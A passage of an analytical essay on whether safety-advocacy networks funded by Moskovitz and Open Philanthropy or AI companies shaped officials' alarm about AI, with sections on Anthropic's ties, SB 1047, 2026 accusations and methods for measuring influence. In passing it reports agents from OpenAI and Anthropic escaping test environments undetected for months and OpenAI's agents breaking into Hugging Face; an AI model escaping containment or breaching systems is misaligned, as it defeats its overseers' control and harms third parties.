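| September 2023 | Jason Matheny of RAND becomes one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| By October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, holds one of Anthropic's four board seats |
| By February 2025 | Anthropic hires Karnofsky |

The personal ties are just as close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and used to live with her brother Dario, its chief executive. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Dario was a researcher at OpenAI and was also advising Open Philanthropy.

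Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had recorded the grant as general support, so OpenAI could spend it more widely than Levine implied. But he was right about equity, since OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to sell.

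Apart from Altman's investment in Asana, the money in the table went from philanthropists to developers. If the network were a channel for the companies, developers would probably be paying the advocates. The philanthropists also got seats on two boards, which gave them a chance to influence the companies. But an investor gains when a company grows, and Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic in 2023 while Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows and think tanks that advised officials on AI. He told Politico that he had invested for the sake of safety, and promised to put any returns into his philanthropy.

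Other donors backed both sides. FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, put $500 million into Anthropic and also funded safety groups. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold Anthropic shares in 2024 for at least $884 million to repay customers. If Anthropic and the safety network had a common origin, we would expect them to share donors even if Anthropic never directed anyone. We would also expect them to share people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism.

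A common origin makes it harder to divide the credit for alarming officials. Dario Amodei's testimony in July 2023 helped to alarm Senator Blumenthal, and Amodei had spent years among people who shared his fears. Someone could therefore give that community part of the credit for his testimony's effect. That would support the rival explanation, but it would be generous to the community, because senators invited Amodei to testify as the head of a leading AI company.

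### The Anthropic stake today

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own the Anthropic shares themselves. The Washington Examiner reported in April 2026 that Moskovitz had moved a stake worth roughly $500 million to "his charity" in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, the New York Times reported that the couple had transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, and that it was now worth billions. Levine, speaking for them, would not name the nonprofit. Jacobine (2026) quotes the Times article in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

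The two valuations are compatible because Anthropic's value rose enormously between them. The transfer was a real sacrifice, and it weakens the claim that Moskovitz funds warnings about AI to get richer. But a financial tie remains, because a nonprofit with Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises. Outsiders also cannot check who controls the nonprofit or which groups it supports without knowing its name.

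Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He had served as a board observer at Anthropic, so he could attend board meetings but not vote. If Anthropic had taken his advice, its shares would probably have been worth less.

### Disagreements in 2023

In 2023 the network and the developers agreed about the danger, but not always about what to do. The Future of Life Institute used its pause letter to ask the leading developers to stop their most valuable work, so it can hardly have been acting for them.

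Licensing divided the developers. Jeff Alstott of RAND was promoting it to congressional staff in April, Altman recommended it to the Senate in May, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June. Alstott was therefore on the same side as OpenAI, although Open Philanthropy was by then closer to Anthropic. If Anthropic had been using the network to convey its views to officials, Clark would not have been arguing against the network's best-known proposal. However, he objected in a tweet, and when Politico asked about Anthropic's policy goals that autumn, its spokespeople would not comment on the record.

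This shows that parts of the network had their own aims in 2023, which is all the premise requires. But the groups that disagreed most openly with the developers did not have the best access to officials. The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause and got a sympathetic mention in a few speeches. RAND helped write an executive order, and its president was close enough to Anthropic to join the company's trust.

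Matheny made his main proposals to Congress in April and June 2023 and joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September, so his seat on the trust cannot explain them. Earlier friendships might have influenced him, but there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic asked him to propose anything. He and Anthropic's founders had worried about similar dangers for years, and each had reasons to want the government to know more about large models.

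The Washington Examiner reported that Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from CSET, helped design the export controls on advanced chips, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. Anthropic's support for the existing controls does not show that it helped create them. The first controls date from October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product.

### California's SB 1047

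In 2024 safety groups and developers fought over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

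The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including weakening the state's power to act before a model had done harm. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

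The center sponsored a bill that three of the largest AI companies fought, which a channel for the industry would not have done. The episode is harder to interpret for Anthropic, because the company and the center ended up on the same side after the company had softened the text. In Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center later accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

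The fight over SB 1047 came a year after officials became alarmed, but it is still useful evidence about 2023. The center wrote the extinction statement that Altman signed in May of that year. Its leaders opposed him soon afterwards over a bill that could cost OpenAI money, so they were probably not working for him when they asked for his signature.

### Who would gain from licensing

A rule can serve a company's interests even if nobody at the company proposed it. Deborah Raji raised this worry in 2023, when she told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". She named OpenAI and Anthropic, both tied to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, as likely winners.

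Levine argued, to the contrary, that rules for the most advanced models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources". He wrote that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because their systems are less dangerous and the rules would not apply to them.

Which of them is right depends on how much the challenger spends. Suppose a licence costs $10 million and companies need one only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up with a $5 million model pays nothing, as Levine said. The licence adds 1 per cent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but 8 per cent to those of a rival that spends $125 million. The rival may also lose months waiting for permission. Licensing could therefore help small companies that stay small while protecting the leaders from their closest competitors, which they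 have most reason to fear.

The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, which fits Raji's view. But most of the largest developers fought SB 1047, although it would have applied only to very expensive models. Evidently they either did not expect the bill to protect them or did not think the protection was worth the burden. SB 1047 would not have required a licence, so it is only a rough test of Raji's argument.

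Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University went further than Raji and told Politico that there was "an agenda to control the development of large language models". To support that claim, he would need evidence about motives. Alstott and Matheny may have recommended a rule because they believed it would prevent a catastrophe, even though it also helped OpenAI. If so, Raji's objection to the rule would still stand, but the network would not have been acting on the companies' behalf.

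### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Senator Ted Cruz alleged this in 2024 in letters to federal agencies about AI specialists on outside salaries. In the letters, which the Washington Examiner quotes, he claimed that large AI companies were "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the Biden administration, and he named Moskovitz.

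In October 2025 David Sacks wrote that Anthropic itself was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

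Sacks's theory is partly plausible, because a company with a large safety team can comply with safety rules more easily than its rivals. But it fits Anthropic's conduct better than the network's. It cannot easily explain why groups that have campaigned for stricter rules since before Anthropic existed keep asking for rules that Anthropic opposes. In November 2026, some of those groups made a very similar accusation against Anthropic.

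### The break with Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement said that Anthropic warns of AI systems that build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first", that it had "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and that it was "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

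The signatories include the heads of the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The center's leaders nevertheless attacked Anthropic when bad publicity could hurt its share price most.

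Many other signatories have little to do with the network. They include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a longstanding critic of effective altruism. Few of them would agree on a law. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined a rare coalition". But the center had organised the statement, so the text is better evidence of the center's views than of a consensus among the signatories.

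The website lists about 90 names with affiliations, none from Coefficient Giving, RAND, CSET or Horizon. Think tanks and funders seldom sign statements about a single company, so their absence is weak evidence that they disagree. But in Washington, the rival explanation relies most heavily on these four institutions, and the break with Anthropic cannot show that they are independent of the company.

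On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, which went further than the statement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

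Anthropic rejects this account of its conduct. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Amodei made a similar case on the day of the listing. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that he compared the pace of AI to driving, saying that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. The protesters wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI.

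The break is strong evidence that many safety groups are independent of Anthropic now, but weaker evidence that they were in 2023. Nolan writes that for most of its history the company counted people working on AI safety among its closest allies, and allies who trust each other can repeat each other's messages without being told to. Still, people who turned against Anthropic when they decided it was reckless presumably cared more about the danger than about the company, and they probably had the same priorities in 2023.

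### The accusations of 2026

Members of the Trump administration treat effective altruism and Anthropic as parts of one movement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and in September the Department of War tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Nolan and Forlini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini observe that opponents of regulation attack the movement partly to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws.

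Conservative outlets and campaign groups published investigations of the network in the same year. Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), and the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* is about Humans First, which recruits Trump supporters to campaign for limits on AI. The campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), and another, the Bull Moose Project, published *The $43 Billion Machine*. The table separates the funding, careers and partnerships that each investigation describes from the conclusion that its writers or their sources draw.

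| Investigation | Reported ties | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mizell | Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, which was considering a $1 billion push on AI | A coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" |
| Wang | Leaders of two nonprofits that supported an open letter had worked for, or taken money from, groups linked to effective altruism | Effective altruists planned a public campaign for a slowdown |
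| Washington Examiner | Effective altruists had a part in founding Humans First | Rich donors may be hiding behind a grassroots group |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | METR, which evaluates AI models, works with Anthropic and RAND | Partisan experts want to control the technology |
| Bull Moose Project | Coefficient Giving has made $3.9 billion in grants; Moskovitz's political donations went only to Democrats | Safety groups are "front groups" for donors |

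Wang's article, which has the most detail, is about *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Wang reports that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, gave a speech at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and worked at a charity that had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. These facts show that people in the network helped with the letter, but not that anyone had planned the campaign before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

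The order of events also counts against Wang's theory. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 21 July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced bills two days later, before the letter appeared. Lieu, who had been worried about AI since January 2023, cited the breach as his reason. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of both men's campaign donations. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings usually combine gifts from employees and political committees.

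Wang also tries to link Guidelight's other leader, Adler, to Anthropic through a donation to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds. A month later, Adler told Nolan that many researchers considered Anthropic the most dangerous AI company. A person can give money to the same cause as a company and still distrust the company completely. The Bull Moose Project's argument has a similar problem. It names the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as parts of the same machine as Anthropic, but both groups' leaders signed the statement against the company.

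The political committee is nonetheless a serious tie. It belongs to Public First, a network that safety advocates created to oppose the industry's political spending, as Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes. Wang reports that most of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, so a developer is funding safety advocates' politics, as one would expect if the safety-advocacy network were a channel for company influence. Public First did not exist in 2023, so its funding is not evidence about what alarmed officials that year, but it gives critics a better case today than they had when Politico first investigated Horizon.

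Crozier's charge in September that Anthropic's allies back supposedly independent groups is therefore right about some of the money, but it does not establish who chooses the groups' messages. The Washington Examiner made that distinction when it wrote about CSET, noting that donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences a greater presence in policy discussions. Even if donors act honestly and openly, officials may hear one side of an argument far more often than the other.

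The accused groups have mostly answered by describing their rules and disclosures. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, told the Washington Examiner that the center "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. NBC disclosed that Tarbell pays the salary of NBC's fellow and that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell.

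Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, which campaigns against strict AI rules, said that Transformer and its staff had taken money from, and worked for, organisations committed to "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI", such as Open Philanthropy and the Tarbell Center. Transformer printed his statement and directed readers to a full list of its donors. The list helps readers judge whether Transformer might be biased, but publishing it doesn't remove any bias.

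Humans First shows that a group's origins may reveal little about its members. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve powerful models before release. Some of Trump's allies suspected that wealthy donors had created the campaign. But Bannon was attacking large technology companies long before Humans First existed, and effective altruists could have helped him organise without giving him his opinions.

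Williams makes the opposite complaint, that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies to stop them. He also thinks the movement is too willing to hand the future over to AI. He and the administration agree that the network and the companies are close, but disagree about which is using the other. The administration thinks the movement is powerful enough to push the industry into a slowdown, while Williams thinks the industry has made the movement compliant. Criticism from both sides does not show that the network is independent, because both critics could be partly right about different groups.

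### Share listings and money for safety groups

Anthropic's listing may soon make safety groups much more dependent on the companies. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year, though only part of it would go to AI safety.

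The founders of Anthropic are an obvious source of money. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven founders' shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent, but Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The figures that Anthropic showed to prospective investors already include a large non-cash expense for giving, according to *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg).

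A group that hopes for some of this money has a reason not to offend its donors. Stan raises this problem about Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate the breach at Hugging Face. If safety groups' budgets rise and fall with the value of AI companies, a harsh report about a developer could reduce the money available for the next report, and the groups could notice this without donors saying anything.

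In 2023 the incentive was much weaker. Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its present value, its shares were hard to sell, and Open Philanthropy's money still came mainly from wealth made at Facebook. So the network's finances were more independent of AI companies when officials first became alarmed than they will probably be in the next few years.

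## How the influences could be separated

A network with its own money and aims may still not have changed anybody's mind. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to separate its effect on officials from the effects of company briefings, ChatGPT and the news. Political scientists have faced the same problem with other lobbies. Most of their methods are better suited to explaining laws than officials' worry, but several can be used with the public evidence about AI.

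### Three ways to measure influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) distinguishes three methods of measuring influence: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. In process tracing, researchers use documents and interviews to reconstruct a decision step by step and see which influence acted at each step. In the attributed influence method, they ask participants or observers who was influential. In the preference attainment method, they measure influence by how close a policy comes to what each group asked for.

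As an example of process tracing, Dür cites Maria Green Cowles, who argued that a group of European industrialists helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles pointed to the group's access to decision-makers, the timing, and how the decisions reflected the group's ideas. The evidence about RAND and Biden's executive order is similar, and by the standards of published research it makes a respectable case that RAND influenced the text. Tracing officials' alarm to RAND would also require a record of what they feared before RAND's drafts arrived, which is still missing.

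The main weakness of process tracing is that evidence for some links in the chain of influence may be missing. If lobbying happens in private, a researcher may find no trace of it and wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Dür therefore expects the method to underestimate influence. It is especially likely to miss the influence of fellows, whose work often doesn't carry their names.

Process tracing also lacks a standard for measuring how much influence a group had. Dür describes an oil shipping forum that prevented the EU from setting up a compensation fund the forum opposed. A researcher still judged the forum's influence to be slight because it concerned technical questions. The reporting threshold that RAND proposed, 10²⁶ operations, raises the same difficulty. A reader who sees the threshold as a technical detail will call RAND's influence small, while one who notices that it determines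 which companies must report will call that influence large.

Asking people is simpler, and their answers can cover private meetings, campaigns and friendships together, but those answers reflect perceptions of influence. Lobby groups also exaggerate their influence to please members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In research on European trade policy, campaigners complained that business had all the influence, and business lobbyists said the same about campaigners. The argument about AI has followed this pattern. For example, Coefficient Giving takes credit for building up a research field, but under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it played down its part in choosing fellows.

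Surveying outside experts instead is risky. Dür warns that they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat earlier studies. An expert surveyed about AI lobbying today would probably remember Politico's headline about a billionaire-backed network, so the survey would measure how widely Politico's story had spread rather than how much the network had influenced officials.

Later statements by members of Congress are a little more informative because they name people. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an article from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders cites a recent conversation with Geoffrey Hinton and recalls the rebellious computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Representative Don Beyer has also cited Hinton. In *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, cites both AI companies and safety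 advocates. He mentions Sam Altman's prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, and the 2023 call for a pause by "Elon Musk and others", which the Future of Life Institute organised. If Sherman's memory is typical, officials who are surveyed will credit famous signatories with some of what campaign groups did.

### What preference attainment would say about 2023

Preference attainment can detect influence that nobody saw, because a successful group should get more of what it wants by whatever route. In the simplest version, a researcher places each group's demand and the final policy on a scale and measures the distance between them. Some researchers also account for the government's starting position. If a group wants P, the government starts at S and the policy ends at D, the group's gain is |P − S| − |P − D|.

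On an invented scale, 0 means no rules for advanced AI and 10 means a moratorium. The government starts at 1 and ends at 4. A campaign group asked for 10 and a company asked for 5. The company seems far more influential because the government ends up 1 point from its goal and 6 points from the group's. But the government moved 3 points closer to both goals. Measuring this change in distance is fairer to groups with extreme demands, but it does not show whether the group, the company or something else moved the government.

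Licensing shows how badly a mechanical score could mislead. Altman and Jeff Alstott of RAND wanted it in 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it, and Biden's order did not include it. Clark got the outcome he wanted, but there is no evidence that his tweet affected anyone in the White House. Officials may have doubted that they had the legal power to require licences, or may never have considered requiring them. When the method overestimates influence, it is usually because it credits groups with outcomes that would have happened anyway.

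Counter-lobbying causes the opposite error. A group that fails to get a law may have prevented a worse one, so the absence of a federal AI law after the industry's 2024 campaign does not mean that safety groups achieved nothing. Preference attainment also cannot separate the influence of groups that want the same thing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety and the heads of three AI companies all wanted officials to take extinction seriously, and officials did, so all of them would receive the highest score.

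Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. For RAND's reporting rules, the two methods lead to the same conclusion. On licensing, a researcher using preference attainment would credit Anthropic with influence, but one using process tracing would find no evidence for it.

### Timing

Safety-advocacy networks were active for years before officials became alarmed, so their presence alone cannot explain the sudden change. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since 2019, and Matheny worked in the White House from 2021. Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked AI policy papers from organisations including CSET, CNAS and RAND. But Daniel Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government had collected between 2016 and 2020, and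 found little attention to dramatic events or to signs of social and ethical problems. Officials' concern about severe risk rose only after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Timing therefore rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that years of funding and persuasion were enough to alarm officials. It does not rule out the possibility that the network influenced officials only once events made them listen. If neither the network nor ChatGPT was enough alone, the years before 2023 would have looked the same. A delay between the network's efforts and officials' alarm would fit Kingdon's framework, which Khanal and colleagues apply to the companies.

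The network was also growing at about the time of ChatGPT's release, and dates alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

Comparing places that experienced the same event but reacted differently would help separate the influences. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026) describes a study in which Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024 and that ChatGPT had little impact on them. If so, ChatGPT did not alarm every legislature. Washington and London may have reacted differently because of the company heads' visits, because of the network or because the European Parliament already had an AI law in progress. Stable narratives are also compatible with growing worry, since legislators can become more anxious while repeating the same narrative.

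The timing fits the developers' influence slightly better. Altman began briefing Congress in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release and just before concern rose. But legislators wanted to meet him because of ChatGPT, so timing can't separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of the product.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, even though the network still had its money and Horizon was still growing. The network's presence was clearly not enough to preserve the policy. But the revocation followed an election, and many of the officials whom AI had alarmed in 2023 had left office, so it doesn't show that those officials had become less alarmed.

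Congressional concern rose again in 2026, in stages. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a roundtable on 16 April at which members of both parties expressed anxieties about AI, some of them existential. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. A letter from Rep. Casar's office then cited those incidents, which Anthropic had failed to detect for months, as a reason for the Speaker to hold hearings.

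The sharpest rise came in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender reports that by the 11th, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reports that they came from both parties.

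A change within three days is much easier to attribute than one spread over the spring of 2023. But a researcher could count Coxon with either the safety-advocacy networks or the AI companies, as with Amodei in 2023, and which group gets credit for alarming Congress would depend largely on that choice.

The same warning also left some officials unmoved. One committee's senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement on whether or how to intervene. These differences suggest that officials' existing beliefs affected their responses, whoever was warning them.

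Statistical studies of timing use the same logic with many more observations. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, to test whether changes in the public's attention came before changes in Congress's. Congress's attention followed the public's for AI in general, but not for AI's ethical side.

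Researchers could repeat this for 2023 by counting how often executives, advocates and legislators mentioned catastrophe each week. Schiff cautions that such methods can only suggest causes. If two groups react to the same news at different speeds, the faster one may seem to lead the other. Spring 2023 would be a particularly hard case because Hinton's departure from Google, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fell within 30 days. Private briefings would not appear in the data.

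### Positions that identify a source

An official's position is a clue to who influenced them only if one side holds it and the other does not. Both sides warned that AI could cause human extinction, so when Rishi Sunak spoke of that risk in 2023, he could have got the idea from the Center for AI Safety, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or from a newspaper.

Among the proposals of 2023, a pause on training larger models was the clearest test of the network's influence, because the leading developers did not want one. But hardly any senior official in Washington or London adopted it. Licensing was a weaker test because it had supporters in both the network and the companies. An official who favoured licensing had probably not got the idea from Anthropic, but could have got it from the network or another company. In 2024, SB 1047 divided the network from the companies more clearly, until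 Anthropic moved towards the position of the bill's sponsors.

These clues stop being useful when companies change their positions. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements by September 2026 and contacted a number of congressional offices on 9 September to urge action. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe OpenAI as the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. A senator who called for binding federal safety rules that month could have been listening to a campaign group, OpenAI's lobbyists or both.

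Sanders took a more distinctive position. Solender reports that Sanders and Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, and the leading developers were not asking for one. The bill is therefore some evidence that advocacy groups, or scientists who agree with them, influenced the policy Sanders wants. It is weaker evidence about what first worried him, because someone already frightened may look for the strongest remedy.

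Officials' vocabulary can help separate the influences more precisely than their policies can, but officials may pick up words indirectly. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, addressed Senator Schumer's group on how to make AI safe. Omaar's written statement discusses the fear of "God-like AI" and traces the phrase to Ian Hogarth's article. If a senator later used the phrase, a researcher might credit Hogarth's warning, though the senator could have learned it from Omaar's statement.

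### Matching text

Text comparison is a more systematic version of the same test. A researcher searches laws, speeches or reports for long runs of words that also appear in a document a group wrote. Researchers can also count how often each word appears in two documents and calculate a similarity score, which is 1 if the documents use words in identical proportions and 0 if they share no words.

The best-known application is to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills together. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. ALEC's bills were more likely to become law where legislators had fewer resources and spent less time on policy, and where they were conservative and saw business as their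 constituency.

Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. More than 30 reporters spent two years on a similar investigation, which found copycat bills in every state, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Text matching can reveal influence that officials would not mention in an interview. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" But text matching will miss a bill that a legislator has thoroughly reworded.

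The ALEC research and Hall and Deardorff's theory both suggest that a senator with few technical staff and an existing fear of AI would be the most eager to use a fellow's draft. Copied text would therefore be poor evidence that the fellow had frightened the senator.

Researchers could do the ALEC studies because they had the original proposals and thousands of bills to search. Biden's order has only one final text, and RAND's drafts are not public. The best available substitutes for those drafts are Matheny's testimony, Alstott's testimony and written comments to federal agencies. A fair comparison would also include company documents and earlier government orders, because officials often copy from one another. Without those, a phrase common among Washington lawyers might be mistaken for RAND's.

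Public comments to federal agencies are a large and growing source of evidence. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But supplying evidence does not prove influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies often mentioned comments without changing the binding text, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's agreement with a group's wishes does not establish capture.

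Hearing transcripts are more useful for tracing alarm. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six hearings that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that their accounts of AI's future were also arguments for particular kinds of regulation. A researcher could search the later hearings for warnings that witnesses gave at earlier ones, such as the estimate that the worst biological dangers were two years away. Senators who repeated a witness's figure probably heard or read it, but repeating it wouldn't show that it worried them.

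### A comparison of offices, with invented numbers

A researcher could compare congressional offices where fellows worked with offices where they did not. The following invented figures give the percentage of each group's public statements on AI that mention catastrophic risk, before and after the fellows arrived.

| Offices | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fellow | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
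| Without a fellow | 8% | 30% | 22 points |

Concern also rose by 22 percentage points in offices without fellows, which is an estimate of how much it would have risen anyway in offices with them. Subtracting this from the 30-point rise in offices with fellows gives an estimated effect of (40 − 10) − (30 − 8) = 8 percentage points. The calculation accounts for the slightly higher starting level in offices with fellows. It assumes that, without fellows, concern would have risen equally in both groups.

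That assumption could be false because of selection, since offices that host fellows may already have been more concerned than others. Suppose half of the offices without fellows belonged to legislators who followed AI closely, and their figure rose from 10 to 40 per cent. The other half belonged to legislators who paid little attention, and their figure rose from 6 to 20 per cent. If each half made the same number of statements, the averages are still 8 and 30. But if every office with a fellow also belonged to a legislator who followed AI closely, the right comparison is with the attentive half, and the effect is zero.

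This is a realistic worry. Martin Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus before he had a Horizon fellow. *What Washington says about AGI*, an attempt to rate every member of Congress, found that three of the members most concerned about AI safety had technical backgrounds: Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s. Members like these might worry about AI and also want a technical fellow.

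A different problem arises when an office has fellows from two funders. Suppose six offices have Horizon fellows. Concern rose by 22 points in four of them, the same as in offices without Horizon fellows, and by 46 in the other two. The average rise is 30, so the estimate is again 8 points. But if those two offices also had fellows partly funded by AI companies, as the offices of Heinrich and Mike Rounds did, the whole apparent effect comes from offices with both kinds of fellow. The company-funded fellows could have caused it, or both kinds together, or the senators' own interest in AI could have led them both to take on the fellows and to become more concerned.

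Even without these problems, a small sample could make the result unreliable. A study might compare six offices with fellows and six without, each making 50 statements before the fellows arrived and 50 after. Suppose that in the offices with fellows, the number of statements that mention catastrophe rises from 30 to 120 out of 300. Five of those offices might have gone from 5 such statements each to 16, the same rise as in the offices without fellows, while one senator went from 5 to 40. Excluding that senator would reduce the estimated effect of the fellows from 8 percentage points to zero.

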